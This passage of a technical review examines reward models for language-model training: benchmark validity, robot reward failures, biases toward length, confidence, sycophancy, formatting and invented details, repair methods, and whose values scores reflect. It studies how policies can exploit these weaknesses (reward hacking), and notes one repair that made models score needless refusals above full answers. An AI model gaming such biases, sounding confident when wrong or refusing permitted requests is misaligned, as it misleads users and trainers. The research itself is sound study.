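Accuracy on the PPE votes predicted these ratings better than the other measures the researchers tried, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they gave most weight to each reward model's weakest prompt categories, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weakness. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings. However, the study covered only nine models, and both the votes and the ratings came from Chatbot Arena users. The study is good evidence that a sample of users' votes can predict what similar users will like later, but weaker evidence that the same votes would predict accuracy or safety.

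In this experiment, sharing a base model with the policy was neither necessary nor sufficient for a good result. InternLM2-7B-Reward comes from a different family of models and raised the policy's rating to 1204. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B was built on the policy's own starting model and left the rating at 1176. The training method may explain the contrast with Malik and colleagues' results. Frick and colleagues used each reward model once, to label responses from the untrained policy. PPO uses the reward model to score new responses throughout training, so the policy can keep moving toward responses that the reward model overrates. The outcome measures also differed, since Frick and colleagues used user votes and Malik and colleagues used mostly test scores.

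A smaller comparison by Wang and colleagues is another reason not to rely on one benchmark. They trained Tulu 3 8B with three reward models. ArmoRM had the highest RewardBench 2 score, 66.5, but the policy trained with it scored lowest on a conversation test, at 71.5. FsfairX scored 62.9 on RewardBench 2, and its policy scored 73.6 on the conversation test. The RMB benchmark covers 49 everyday uses, and its developers also found that pairwise accuracy correlates only weakly with the quality of the resulting policies, as *UXBench Pro* (2026) notes.

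A developer choosing a reward model for best-of-N selection can reasonably start with the top few on a leaderboard and compare them on their own prompts. For reinforcement learning, a benchmark is useful mainly for ruling out weak models. Among decent reward models, a few more points on the leaderboard matter less than whether the model's base model and training prompts match the policy's.

### Robots and missing failures

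A test can also miss a serious weakness because it contains the wrong kind of behaviour. Reward models for robots score each frame of a video showing an attempt at a task. Researchers have often tested them by checking that the scores rise during videos of successful attempts. A reward model can pass such a test by learning that later frames look closer to completion, even if it can't recognise a mistake.

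In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) instead compared scores from three recent reward models with human judgements of real robot attempts, good and bad. The videos came from RoboArena, a project in which people run robots at several sites and rate each attempt from 0 to 100. The models were ReWind, which was trained on successful demonstrations and copies altered to resemble failures; GVL, which prompts GPT-5 to assess the frames; and Dopamine, a vision-language model trained to estimate progress. For each pair of attempts at a task, the researchers added up each model's scores for all the frames and checked whether the better-rated attempt had the higher total.

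The three models ranked 72% to 77% of the pairs correctly for picking up and placing objects. Accuracy fell to the low or mid 60s for pouring and for turning objects around, and to between 52% and 62% for tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard, which is not far above chance. In a separate video, a robot told to lift a lid without touching a bowl knocked the lid into the bowl, and all three models still gave high scores. When another robot spilled nuts beside the plate, the scores from GVL and ReWind kept rising.

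Some of the drop in accuracy may come from the raters, since people could well disagree more about tool use than about whether a cup reached its place. Without a measure of agreement for each type of task, the highest accuracy a model could reach is unknown. The collision and the spill are not ambiguous in this way, because the robots plainly failed to follow their instructions.

Tian and colleagues blame a shortage of failures in the training data, which roboticists often filter out or never release. They tested this by adding examples of failure to GVL's prompt. Written descriptions made little difference. Adding videos of the failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding frame-by-frame scores as well improved it by about 10% on pouring and tool use. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the benefit on unfamiliar tasks may be smaller.

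### A test procedure for developers

These results suggest a procedure that a developer can carry out before committing to a reward model.

1. Collect fresh prompts from the people or tasks the policy will serve, and keep them out of all training data. Have several people label at least some of the pairs, to estimate the ceiling.
2. Use responses from the policy that the reward model will train. Include real failures, and wrong answers that look better than the right ones. Where answers are checkable, leave out prompts that the policy nearly always gets right or wrong. Frick and colleagues generally dropped those with fewer than 10% or more than 90% correct responses.
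3. Report accuracy separately for each domain, beside its ceiling, and give particular attention to the lowest result. Each domain needs enough pairs. An accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 6 points with 160 pairs and 2.5 points with 1,000.
4. Try the best two or three candidates in a small downstream run. Best-of-16 selection is a cheap start because it needs no training. If the goal is reinforcement learning, follow it with short training runs that use the same policy, prompts and settings for each candidate.

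Downstream results should be scored by people or against answer keys, because the reward model's own score will rise whether or not the responses improve. The tasks also need to leave room for a better judge to improve the results. When Chen and colleagues had judges choose among ten answers to each school mathematics problem, an ordinary judge reached 97.7% and Skill-RM 97.8%. A perfect judge would have reached only 97.9%, so the task could not distinguish Skill-RM from the ordinary judge. On harder programming problems, a perfect judge would have done much better than either.

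Best-of-16 is only a partial substitute for a training run. In one experiment in *PoEM* (2026), it achieved 70% of the gain in reward that reinforcement learning produced with the same reward model. *PoEM* also predicts the result of a run by combining policies already trained against other reward models. With five smaller reward models from the same family, the prediction matched the full gain, and on 325 of 347 prompts it was closer to the trained policy than a second training run was. With nine reward models from other families, it achieved 60% of the gain. These results cover a single target reward model and measure its score, not the quality of the responses, so a developer still needs to save the policy at several points during a short run and have people compare its answers at each point.

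## Finding and removing wrongly rewarded features

A reward model can do well on held-out judgements partly by rewarding features that merely accompany good answers. If raters choose thorough answers, and thorough answers tend to be long, a score that rises with length will predict many of their choices but also favour padding. Comparing scores with lengths across ordinary responses can't distinguish a reward for length from a reward for quality, because length and quality vary together.

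### Changing one feature at a time

Researchers therefore run controlled tests. They change one feature of a response, keep its content the same, and see whether the score moves. For example, one version of an answer might state three benefits of exercise in a sentence, and another might put the same three in a numbered list. If the sentence scores 1.0 and the list 1.6, the format is worth 0.6 points on this prompt. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, define the strength of a reward model's preference for a feature $A$ as the average of such differences:

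$$R(A)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y_{A})-r(x,y_{\neg A})\big]$$

where $y_A$ and $y_{\neg A}$ are versions of the same response with and without the feature.

A positive value isn't necessarily a fault, since people may also prefer the list. To show that the reward is wrong, researchers need a standard from outside the reward model, such as an answer key, people's votes or a stronger language model's judgment.

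A language model usually makes the edits, and it may change more than it was asked to, such as tidying the grammar while adding jargon. To account for this, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, have a language model add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compare the two rewritten versions because both contain the model's other changes.

### Five reward models and an answer key

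*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, mostly on questions with known answers. Three were Skywork V2 models, including the leader on RewardBench 2. The other two were a model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

To test for length bias, the researchers collected one correct and one wrong solution to each of a set of school maths problems. Correct and wrong solutions both averaged under 200 words. A language model then expanded each correct solution to about 480 words. A reward model that ignores length should score the correct solution above the wrong one equally often before and after the expansion.

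To test for a bias against uncertainty, the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer. To test for sycophancy, they added a wrong guess to the user's question, and counted only questions where the reward model had scored the right answer highest without the guess. The table gives percentages, except in the fourth column, which gives percentage points.

| Reward model | Correct answer preferred, concise | Correct answer preferred, long | Drop in accuracy when the correct answer is hedged | Sides with the user's wrong guess |
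|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 9.4 | 63.3 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 30.6 | 43.1 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 23.1 | 23.7 |
| Ai2, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 22.6 | 58.3 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 27.1 | 30.8 |

The DeBERTa model has the familiar bias toward longer answers. It does no better than chance when the solutions are of similar length, but picks the correct one 84% of the time when the correct one is padded. The four newer models have the opposite bias. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this correction can go too far. Some penalty is fair, because a 480-word solution to a school problem is worse writing than a 170-word one, but it shouldn't be large enough to rank a wrong answer above a correct one. The reversal may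 be specific to padded solutions. On the more varied responses in RewardBench 2, all five models' scores still rose with length, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.61.

Hedging lowered accuracy by 22.6 points on average. When both answers were wrong, the reward models also tended to score the more confident one higher. On maths questions, the Skywork Llama model scored the hedged wrong answer higher only 0.7% of the time. A policy can therefore raise its score by sounding confident, whether or not its answer is right.

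The models favoured users' wrong guesses in 24% to 63% of cases, and the rate varied widely by subject. The Skywork Llama model's rate was 12% on one set of factual questions and 51% on school maths. Some of the DeBERTa model's 63% may reflect instability rather than agreement, since its judgements are so uncertain that any added sentence might change them.

The order of the options mattered too. When the prompt listed possible answers in a sentence, the Skywork Llama model's accuracy on school maths differed by 24 points depending on whether the right answer came first or last. On BigBench, a varied collection of reasoning tasks, the order made no difference. The newer models tended to favour the first option, while the DeBERTa model tended to favour the last.

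Finally, Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models prefer the writing style of particular language models. For each of 4,800 responses, they measured how likely each of ten language models was to produce it compared with the other nine, then correlated these relative likelihoods with the reward scores. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. This test provides weaker evidence than the others because it doesn't hold quality fixed, and a response that a Qwen model is unusually likely to write may also be better. If the effect is real, it could partly explain why reward models work best with policies built on the same base model.

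### Comparing scores with people's choices

No objectively correct answer exists for whether jargon or flattery makes a response better, so Bharadwaj and colleagues asked people. For each of five features, they made 100 pairs of responses and took the majority choice of three people on each pair. They compared these choices with those of four reward models, all trained on an earlier Skywork dataset.

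The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Disagreement exceeded 50% for jargon and for vague answers, which the models chose far more often than people did. The models chose padded answers 60.1% of the time, also more often than people did. They chose lists 89.5% of the time, but people chose them about as often, so this preference was mostly not an error. The reward models chose flattering answers slightly less often than people did. Language models prompted as judges chose them roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about half the time for people.

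Raters showed only a mild preference for jargon in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when one response used jargon and the other didn't, they chose the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models amplify such imbalances. Part of the amplification comes from counting how often the model scores the jargon response higher, regardless of the margin. A Bradley-Terry model that fits the raters' preference exactly adds only 0.18 points for jargon, but if two responses match in every other way, the one with jargon scores higher every time.

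A simpler check is to count how often a reward model gives the higher score to the response that the human rater rejected. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) did this for an OpenAssistant DeBERTa model on the 160,800 pairs of HH-RLHF. Training on those pairs raised the model's agreement with the human labels from 57% to 74%, leaving 26% on which it still disagreed. On 8% of the pairs, the model agreed with the label before training but disagreed afterwards. Training did teach the model to reward harmlessness. Other things being equal, a harmless response scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one before training and 2.09 points higher after it.

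The 26% does not measure bias, since people often disagree with one another at about that rate. Revel and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to compare the responses for helpfulness and harm. Excluding ties, its choice matched the human label on 86% of the pairs that the reward model had scored correctly both before and after training, but on only 34% of the pairs that the reward model had got wrong both times. Many of the labels on the second set of pairs were probably mistakes or close calls, although GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model could also share a bias.

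A rewriting test gave more direct evidence that the reward model wrongly rewarded positive tone. A language model reworded 1% of the pairs without changing their meaning, and the reward model's agreement with the labels fell by three points. Errors were more likely when the rewording made the rejected response more positive or the preferred response less positive, though each change raised the odds of an error by only about 12%.

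### Searching for unknown biases

All these tests cover features that somebody had already thought of. Wang and colleagues used language models to look for other features in the Skywork V2 Llama model.

1. For each of 20 topics, such as Python debugging or conspiracy theories, several language models wrote responses and the reward model scored them. Another language model read the responses and scores and proposed features that high-scoring responses tended to share.
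2. A language model rewrote responses with and without each feature. The reward model scored both versions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged which was better.
3. The program kept the features that the reward model liked most and Claude liked least, asked a language model for variations on them, and repeated the test.
4. The researchers retested the survivors on new prompts, with three different language models doing the rewriting, and removed any that people would not find undesirable.

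A feature counted as a bias if $R(A)$ was positive and Claude preferred the version with the feature less than half the time. The search produced 17 candidates, and 10 passed a final test on unseen prompts.

The strangest wrongly rewarded feature was triple spaces between words in answers about politics. The search found it by luck. One sampled response contained a typo, so the search first proposed spelling errors, which the reward model scored lower. Later variations were doubled words, which it also scored lower, and then extra spaces, which it scored higher.

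More worryingly, the search found that on questions about events that never happened, the reward model favoured answers containing an uncited quotation from an official. When the researchers then tested invented details in general, these raised the score by 2.52 points on average, but Claude preferred answers containing them only 16% of the time. When users asked for help with unethical behaviour, the reward model also favoured answers that described the mistakes that get people caught.

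The same study shows that an average over many prompts can hide a bias. Lists raised the score by 2.30 points in how-to guides but by only 0.02 across a broad mix of prompts. Bold text raised it slightly in both cases, and emojis lowered it in both.

Some of the ten biases are debatable. One was suggesting that a user distressed by a conspiracy theory speak to a mental health professional, which many people would consider good advice. *RewardExplainer* (2026) relies more on human judgement. It keeps a proposed bias only if the reward model's preference differed from a person's on the pair the bias was drawn from, and the feature passes a controlled test in both directions. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model to guide the search for its own failures, then retrain it on what they find.

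A search can also miss biases. In the first step of Wang and colleagues' method, the language model rarely proposed features that nearly all or almost none of the sampled responses had, and the search found nothing for 13 of the 20 topics. A policy may also never exploit some of the biases found, such as one involving triple spaces, which it is unlikely to start writing.

### Adding counterfactual pairs

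Once developers know of a bias, they can train against it. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs of responses in which neither had the unwanted feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, leaving the preferred one unchanged. Further training on these pairs taught the reward models to associate jargon, for example, with rejected responses.

The reward model's average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and its RewardBench scores hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The new pairs always put the feature in the rejected response, so they also lowered scores where the reward model had not overrated the feature. Whether this is a drawback for flattery depends on whether a reward model should favor flattery as people do.

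### Removing a direction from the hidden state

Fein and colleagues tried a repair that needs no retraining. They ran the reward model on examples with and without a feature and averaged the final hidden states of each group. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction $p$ that represents the feature. They then removed that direction from every hidden state $h$ before computing the score:

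$$h'=h-\alpha\,(p\cdot h)\,p$$

With $\alpha=1$, nothing along $p$ remains.

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. The first rises with correctness and the second with length, and the final layer gives them weights of 1 and 0.5. A short correct answer at (3, 2) scores $3+1=4$, and a long wrong one at (2, 5) scores $2+2.5=4.5$. If $p$ is (0, 1), the projection changes the hidden states to (3, 0) and (2, 0). The scores become 3 and 2, so the correct answer now scores higher.

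When the final layer is linear, this is the same as editing its weights $w$, because $w\cdot h'=\big(w-\alpha(w\cdot p)\,p\big)\cdot h$. *BiasReducer* (2026) edits those weights directly and chooses which features to correct, and how strongly, for each new dataset.

The projection worked well for length in some models. The Ai2 model's accuracy on long correct solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, while its accuracy on concise ones barely changed. The Skywork Llama model gained only two points. The DeBERTa model fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, which shows that its success on long solutions had depended entirely on their length. The projection also nearly eliminated the average penalty of 22.6 points for hedging. Removing position information helped the DeBERTa model a lot and the Skywork Llama model much less.

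Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by at most 0.8 points on average. Fein and colleagues report no significant loss, but they set the acceptable loss at five points, which is as large as the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard. Before the hedging repair, the Skywork Llama model always preferred a direct correct answer to a hedged one on maths questions it could judge correctly. Afterwards it did so only 60% of the time, although the direct answer is better by the researchers' own standard.

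The strength of the correction also needs tuning for each model. In a related test, the researchers measured how well a reward model's preference for the labels "low", "medium" or "high" confidence correlated with its accuracy. Full removal raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork model but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. Removing the length direction made little difference to the answers a user would see. When each reward model chose among 64 solutions to a maths problem, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

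### Suppressing sparse features

A single direction can mix several things together. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead use sparse autoencoders to break each hidden state into a few active features. They had a language model write 500 answers twice, once with Markdown formatting, such as bold text and headings, and once as plain text. They selected the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to the formatting, including one that responds to the double asterisks that mark bold text. When the reward model scores a response, SteerRM sets these features to zero and rebuilds the hidden state without them.

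The researchers compared this with a cruder method, which takes the average difference between the hidden states of formatted and plain responses and subtracts it from every response's hidden state. The table shows the RM-Bench accuracy of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the six reward models in their main test. In the hard comparisons, the wrong answer is the more elaborate one.

| Method | Easy | Normal | Hard |
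|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 88.9 | 74.9 | 47.3 |
| Average difference subtracted | 20.8 | 54.0 | 81.5 |
| SteerRM | 83.9 | 74.1 | 56.5 |

Subtracting the average difference reversed the bias, so the model preferred plain answers whether or not they were right. The model also lost most of its ability to judge content. Sun and colleagues conclude that a sparse decomposition is necessary. But their cruder method subtracts the same average from every response, formatted or not, in several layers, so its failure isn't evidence against the projection that Fein and colleagues used.

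Across the six models, SteerRM raised accuracy on the hard comparisons by an average of 7.3 points and lowered it on the easy ones by 5.1. Some loss on the easy comparisons is expected, because the models had been getting some of them right by rewarding formatting. In the table, SteerRM closes about a third of the accuracy gap between easy and hard comparisons. RM-Bench also varies length, which these features don't target.

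Features found in one reward model do not always transfer well to another. When the researchers applied the Skywork model's features to the Tulu 3 reward model, accuracy on the hard comparisons rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but accuracy on the easy ones fell from 91.9% to 54.2%. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) proposes another way to correct reward models without retraining, aimed at five style biases, including length and the number of paragraphs.

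### Reweighting the training data

*Patterning in Practice*, published in September 2026, describes a repair that keeps the existing preference pairs but changes how much each one counts. It relies on a quantity called susceptibility, which estimates how the loss on a benchmark would change if one training pair had more weight:

$$\chi_j=-\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi,\ \ell_j-L\big]$$

Here $\phi$ is the loss on the benchmark, $\ell_j$ is the loss on pair $j$, and $L$ is the average training loss. The researchers sample many slightly different versions of the trained network and calculate the covariance across them. If the versions that fit a pair unusually well also do well on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, giving that pair more weight should improve the model on those comparisons.

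The researchers calculated susceptibilities for 74,508 Skywork pairs, then solved for weights that would raise the loss on easy comparisons and lower it on hard ones. About 5% of the pairs got negative weights, so the researchers swapped the labels on those pairs. They then retrained the reward model, based on Gemma 2 9B. A second version set separate targets for each domain, such as chat or code.

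| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Reweighted by difficulty | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Reweighted by difficulty and domain | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

The first version's accuracy rose 14.2 points on hard comparisons and fell 14.0 points on easy ones. On hard chat comparisons it rose from 29.9% to 65.9%, but on hard code comparisons it stayed at about 29%.

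The worst side effect was on safety prompts that a model should answer, where accuracy on the easy comparisons fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. In these pairs the right response is a full answer and the wrong one is often a short refusal, so a model trained to penalise length starts to score needless refusals above full answers. The researchers traced most of the damage to a small group of training pairs in which raters had rejected a short refusal, and confirmed this with a further experiment. With the other repairs, it is harder to find the data behind a side effect.

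The gains may be smaller elsewhere, because the researchers used RM-Bench both to set the weights and to test the result, and consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings. Better data can also improve accuracy more than new weights. The Skywork V2 Llama model, trained on curated pairs, scored far higher on the hard comparisons (86.5%), though it also rewards triple spaces and invented details.

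### Why sycophancy resists the linear repair

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove a direction for agreement, which they calculated from answers that did and did not match the user's guess. On BigBench, the Skywork Llama model then favoured wrong guesses 17.7% of the time, down from 30.5%. But on questions it had got wrong unaided, it accepted correct guesses only 16.0% of the time, down from 35.9%. On school maths, the Ai2 model favoured wrong guesses more often (88.7%, up from 75.6%) and accepted correct guesses on such questions far less often (27.6%, down from 96.3%).

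A correct answer stays correct at any length, so a reward model can lose information about length without losing much about quality. But agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong. If the hidden state represents agreement in the same way whether the user is right or wrong, removing the direction that represents it penalises agreement in both cases.

The direction also overlaps with useful signals, perhaps because users are often right and raters reward agreement with them. In the two-number example, suppose the agreement direction is (0.6, 0.8), which lies partly along correctness. If two answers differ only in correctness, by 2, the projection reduces the gap between their scores from 2 to 0.8. The projection therefore makes the reward model less sycophantic partly by making it worse at recognising correct answers.

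A fix would therefore have to teach the reward model when agreeing with the user is wrong. One way would be to train it on matched questions in which the user's guess is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, with the correct answer preferred each time. The counterfactual pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues made don't do this, because the flattering response is always the rejected one.

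## Whose values a reward model reflects

Researchers can use an answer key to show that rewarding length or flattery is a mistake, but no such key exists for questions on which people disagree because they hold different values. On those questions, a reward model's scores depend on whose ratings it learned from, how training combined them, and the base model, which favours some answers over others before any training on ratings.

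### Conflicting preferences and a single score

Suppose 55% of raters rank response A above B and B above C, while the other 45% rank B above C and C above A. Each rater is consistent, and a majority prefers A to both of the others. But if the training data contains equally many comparisons of each pair, a Bradley-Terry reward model scores B highest, with best-fitting scores of about 0.5 for B, 0 for A and −1 for C.

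| Comparison | Raters' choices | Prediction from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 55% choose A | 37% choose A |
| A or C | 55% choose A | 73% choose A |
| B or C | 100% choose B | 82% choose B |

No set of scores matches all three results. Training adjusts the scores until each response's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. B wins 45% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, so it averages 72.5%, while A averages only 55%.

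*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that this happens in general. When training compares all pairs equally often, the scores rank responses by the average share of comparisons they win. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate more points the higher each voter ranks it. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can fit any set of scores, so it describes real training only approximately.

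B is arguably a reasonable winner, since every rater ranks it first or second and 45% rank A last. Oddly, though, whether A or B scores higher depends on C. If the developers had never collected responses like C, the same raters' choices would have put A 0.2 points ahead of B.

A majority can also outvote people who have much more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. If the information is worth 10 points to the 20% of users with low incomes and minus 1 point to everyone else, it is worth 1.2 points on average but loses 80% of its comparisons.

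The user's income is an example of what the researchers call hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rating but isn't given to the reward model as input. Other examples are the instructions a rater followed and their mood at the time. If hidden context only adds the same kind of random noise to every response, the scores still rank responses by their average value to people. Otherwise they may not, and the researchers prove that no method can always recover that ranking from comparisons alone, because a choice doesn't record how much the rater cares. Absolute ratings can record this, and regression on them recovers the average, but only if people use the rating scale in the same way.

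Borda count also gives voters a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example with three responses, A's supporters could make A win by pretending to prefer C to B. B's average would fall to 45%, below A's 55%. Hired raters have little reason to do this, but people voting on a public website might, if they care how chatbots treat a political issue.

### Scoring with a distribution

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to have the reward model output a distribution of possible scores for each response. In one version, the network predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the probability that a rater prefers response $a$ to response $b$ is

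$$P(a\succ b)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A response that some raters love and others hate gets a large $\sigma$. Unlike a measure of uncertainty due to scarce data, this spread should remain however many ratings the developers collect.

Developers can then avoid divisive responses by ranking them by a low percentile of their scores instead of the mean. Suppose a helpful but dangerous answer has a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and a refusal has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The dangerous answer has the higher mean, but the refusal ranks higher by first percentile, at −0.7 compared with −3.7.

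The researchers tested this on HH-RLHF, where half the labels record which response was more helpful and half record which was less harmful. The reward model had no information about which question each rater had answered. The researchers then measured how often it scored a harmful response above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around a chatbot's safeguards. The table gives these results as percentages. The distributional model is a second version of the reward model that assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores.

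| Reward model | Training labels | Harmful response preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| Distributional, ranked by mean | Both | 32.1 | 66.2 |
| Distributional, ranked by first percentile | Both | 13.4 | 66.2 |

The method also detected a conflict in the combined data. In the version with a mean and standard deviation, the response itself explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the combined data.

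The conflict in this test came from two sets of instructions, so the results don't show how well the method handles groups of people with different values. Ranking by a low percentile also gives most weight to whoever objects most strongly. That is sensible for dangerous requests, but on questions about religion or politics it would favour bland answers that offend nobody.

### Values inherited from the base model

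Even if raters agreed about everything, their ratings would not fully determine a reward model's scores. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) introduced exhaustive token search. They had ten leading reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contained about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2. Because the search covers every token, it includes any surprising answer that is a single token long.

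The ten models' rankings differed widely. The models also gave very low scores to words for certain groups of people. One Gemma-based model scored "blacks" almost as low as "killers" and "massacres". The researchers suggest that training for harmlessness may be responsible. If raters reject abusive responses about a group, a reward model could learn to penalise any mention of the group.

Two of the reward models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but they favored different answers to a question about the best thing. The one built on Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest. Christian, Thompson and colleagues investigated this difference in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), using 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst.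 They used a psychologists' dictionary of words for agency (individual goals, such as freedom and success) and communion (relationships, such as love and family).

Across ten reward models, those built on Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than those built on Gemma did. The pattern reversed when the models scored answers naming the worst thing. The effect was medium-sized and concerned only relative preferences. Even the Llama-based models averaged more communion words (3.7) than agency words (2.3) among their ten highest-scoring tokens, while the Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words.

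The researchers found the same difference in the base models. They compared the probabilities that Llama and Gemma chat models of various sizes gave to each answer. In all 21 pairings, Llama leaned more towards "Freedom" and Gemma more towards "Love". The versions not trained as assistants showed the same split between agency and communion, so the split dates back at least to pretraining.

Christian and colleagues tested whether preference data removes the difference by training small reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. With a different dataset, they varied the number of pairs from 13,000 to 106,000. Largely removing the gap took about 100,000 pairs, more than twice as many as HelpSteer3-Preference contains. A third base model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5,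 leaned towards communion even more than Gemma, and its gap with the other two remained after training on the largest dataset.

Another team's reward models still showed a clear gap between Llama and Gemma after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs, but that team used a method designed to preserve the base model's language abilities. Christian and colleagues also trained only a small set of added weights, which may leave more of the base model's leanings in place than full training would. One-word answers to odd questions are also far from ordinary use, and few preference pairs directly involve them.

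The finding still complicates the advice to build the reward model on the policy's own base model, because a reward model that shares the policy's leanings is less likely to correct them.

Inherited values can also be good. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, had four pretrained language models label everyday moral judgements without human help. An algorithm searched for labels that were logically consistent and that the model could easily predict from one another. These labels matched people's at least 81% of the time. Three of the four models did slightly better after training on these labels than after training on human ones. Much of everyday morality therefore seems to be present in language models before anyone collects ratings, but this is evidence only about norms that most people share.

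### Tests of opinions, stereotypes and moral judgement

Surveys can show more directly whose views a reward model favours. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) took 493 questions from US opinion polls and had seven open reward models score each possible answer. Elle converted the scores into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups. If a reward model gave "yes" 70% and a group split evenly between yes and no, the alignment would be 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match.

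The level of alignment depended mostly on the reward model, but the order of the groups was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models aligned best with people from the American South and people with less formal education, and worst with some religious groups and people with more extreme political views.

This order may partly reflect how much each group's members agree with one another, rather than whose views the models score higher. A reward model that scores all the answers about equally will be closest to groups whose members disagree and furthest from groups with firm, shared views. The seven models are also old, and most of the data dates from 2024.

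*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* reports tests of newer and stronger models on safety, morality, ethical reasoning and social bias. Its five main models did well on questions with widely accepted answers. They picked the action that followed a moral norm in 88% to 95% of cases, even when they were not given the norm.

The results on stereotypes were less consistent. In the StereoSet test, a reward model scores continuations of a sentence about a person, including one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork model preferred the stereotype in 51% of pairs overall, because opposite biases cancelled out in the average. It preferred the stereotype in 64% of pairs about gender and 58% about occupation, but only 43% about race and 40% about religion. Of 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes and none preferred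 the opposite.

Reward models can also avoid stereotypes by favoring irrelevant text. InternLM2-7B scored an irrelevant sentence above a sensible but stereotypical one in 56% of pairs, but this preference reversed when the researchers added an explicit instruction to continue the text.

Different tests of the same bias also gave different results. Of the five main models, ArmoRM had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on StereoSet, but it showed almost no gender bias on WinoGender, which changes only the gender of a person in a sentence. A developer who ran only WinoGender would have missed the preference for stereotypes.

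Reward models that scored higher on RewardBench tended to show better moral judgement and fewer stereotypes about race and religion, but not fewer about gender or occupation. The link with stereotypes about race and religion disappeared when the researchers compared models only with others from the same base-model family. This fits Christian and colleagues' finding that the base model matters, although newer families also differ in their training data.

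### Broader rater pools

The most obvious response is to collect ratings from a wider range of people. PRISM contains 27,172 exchanges between people and language models, and records nine characteristics of each person, including age, religion, education and region. Community Alignment collected ratings in several countries and languages. Both datasets let researchers compare how preferences differ between groups.

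A broader pool of raters is necessary for a reward model to reflect views that the usual contractors don't hold. But broadening the pool doesn't change how training combines the ratings. In the example above, B would still beat A even with a perfectly representative sample of students, because the majority would outvote those with low incomes on the Pell Grant.

The responses also have to differ in the values they express, and those in Community Alignment differ more than those in PRISM. Developers can then use the information about raters to train separate models for different groups or to give some ratings more weight. If they pool all the ratings and use the ordinary loss, the reward model never receives that information.

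### Steering by a stated profile

Developers can describe the user to the reward model instead of averaging over users. Elle tried this with demographic labels, for example by telling the model to answer as if it were female. The effects were small, and in most cases the models matched the target group better without the label. Demographic labels predict an individual's opinions poorly, so even a better reward model might gain little from them.

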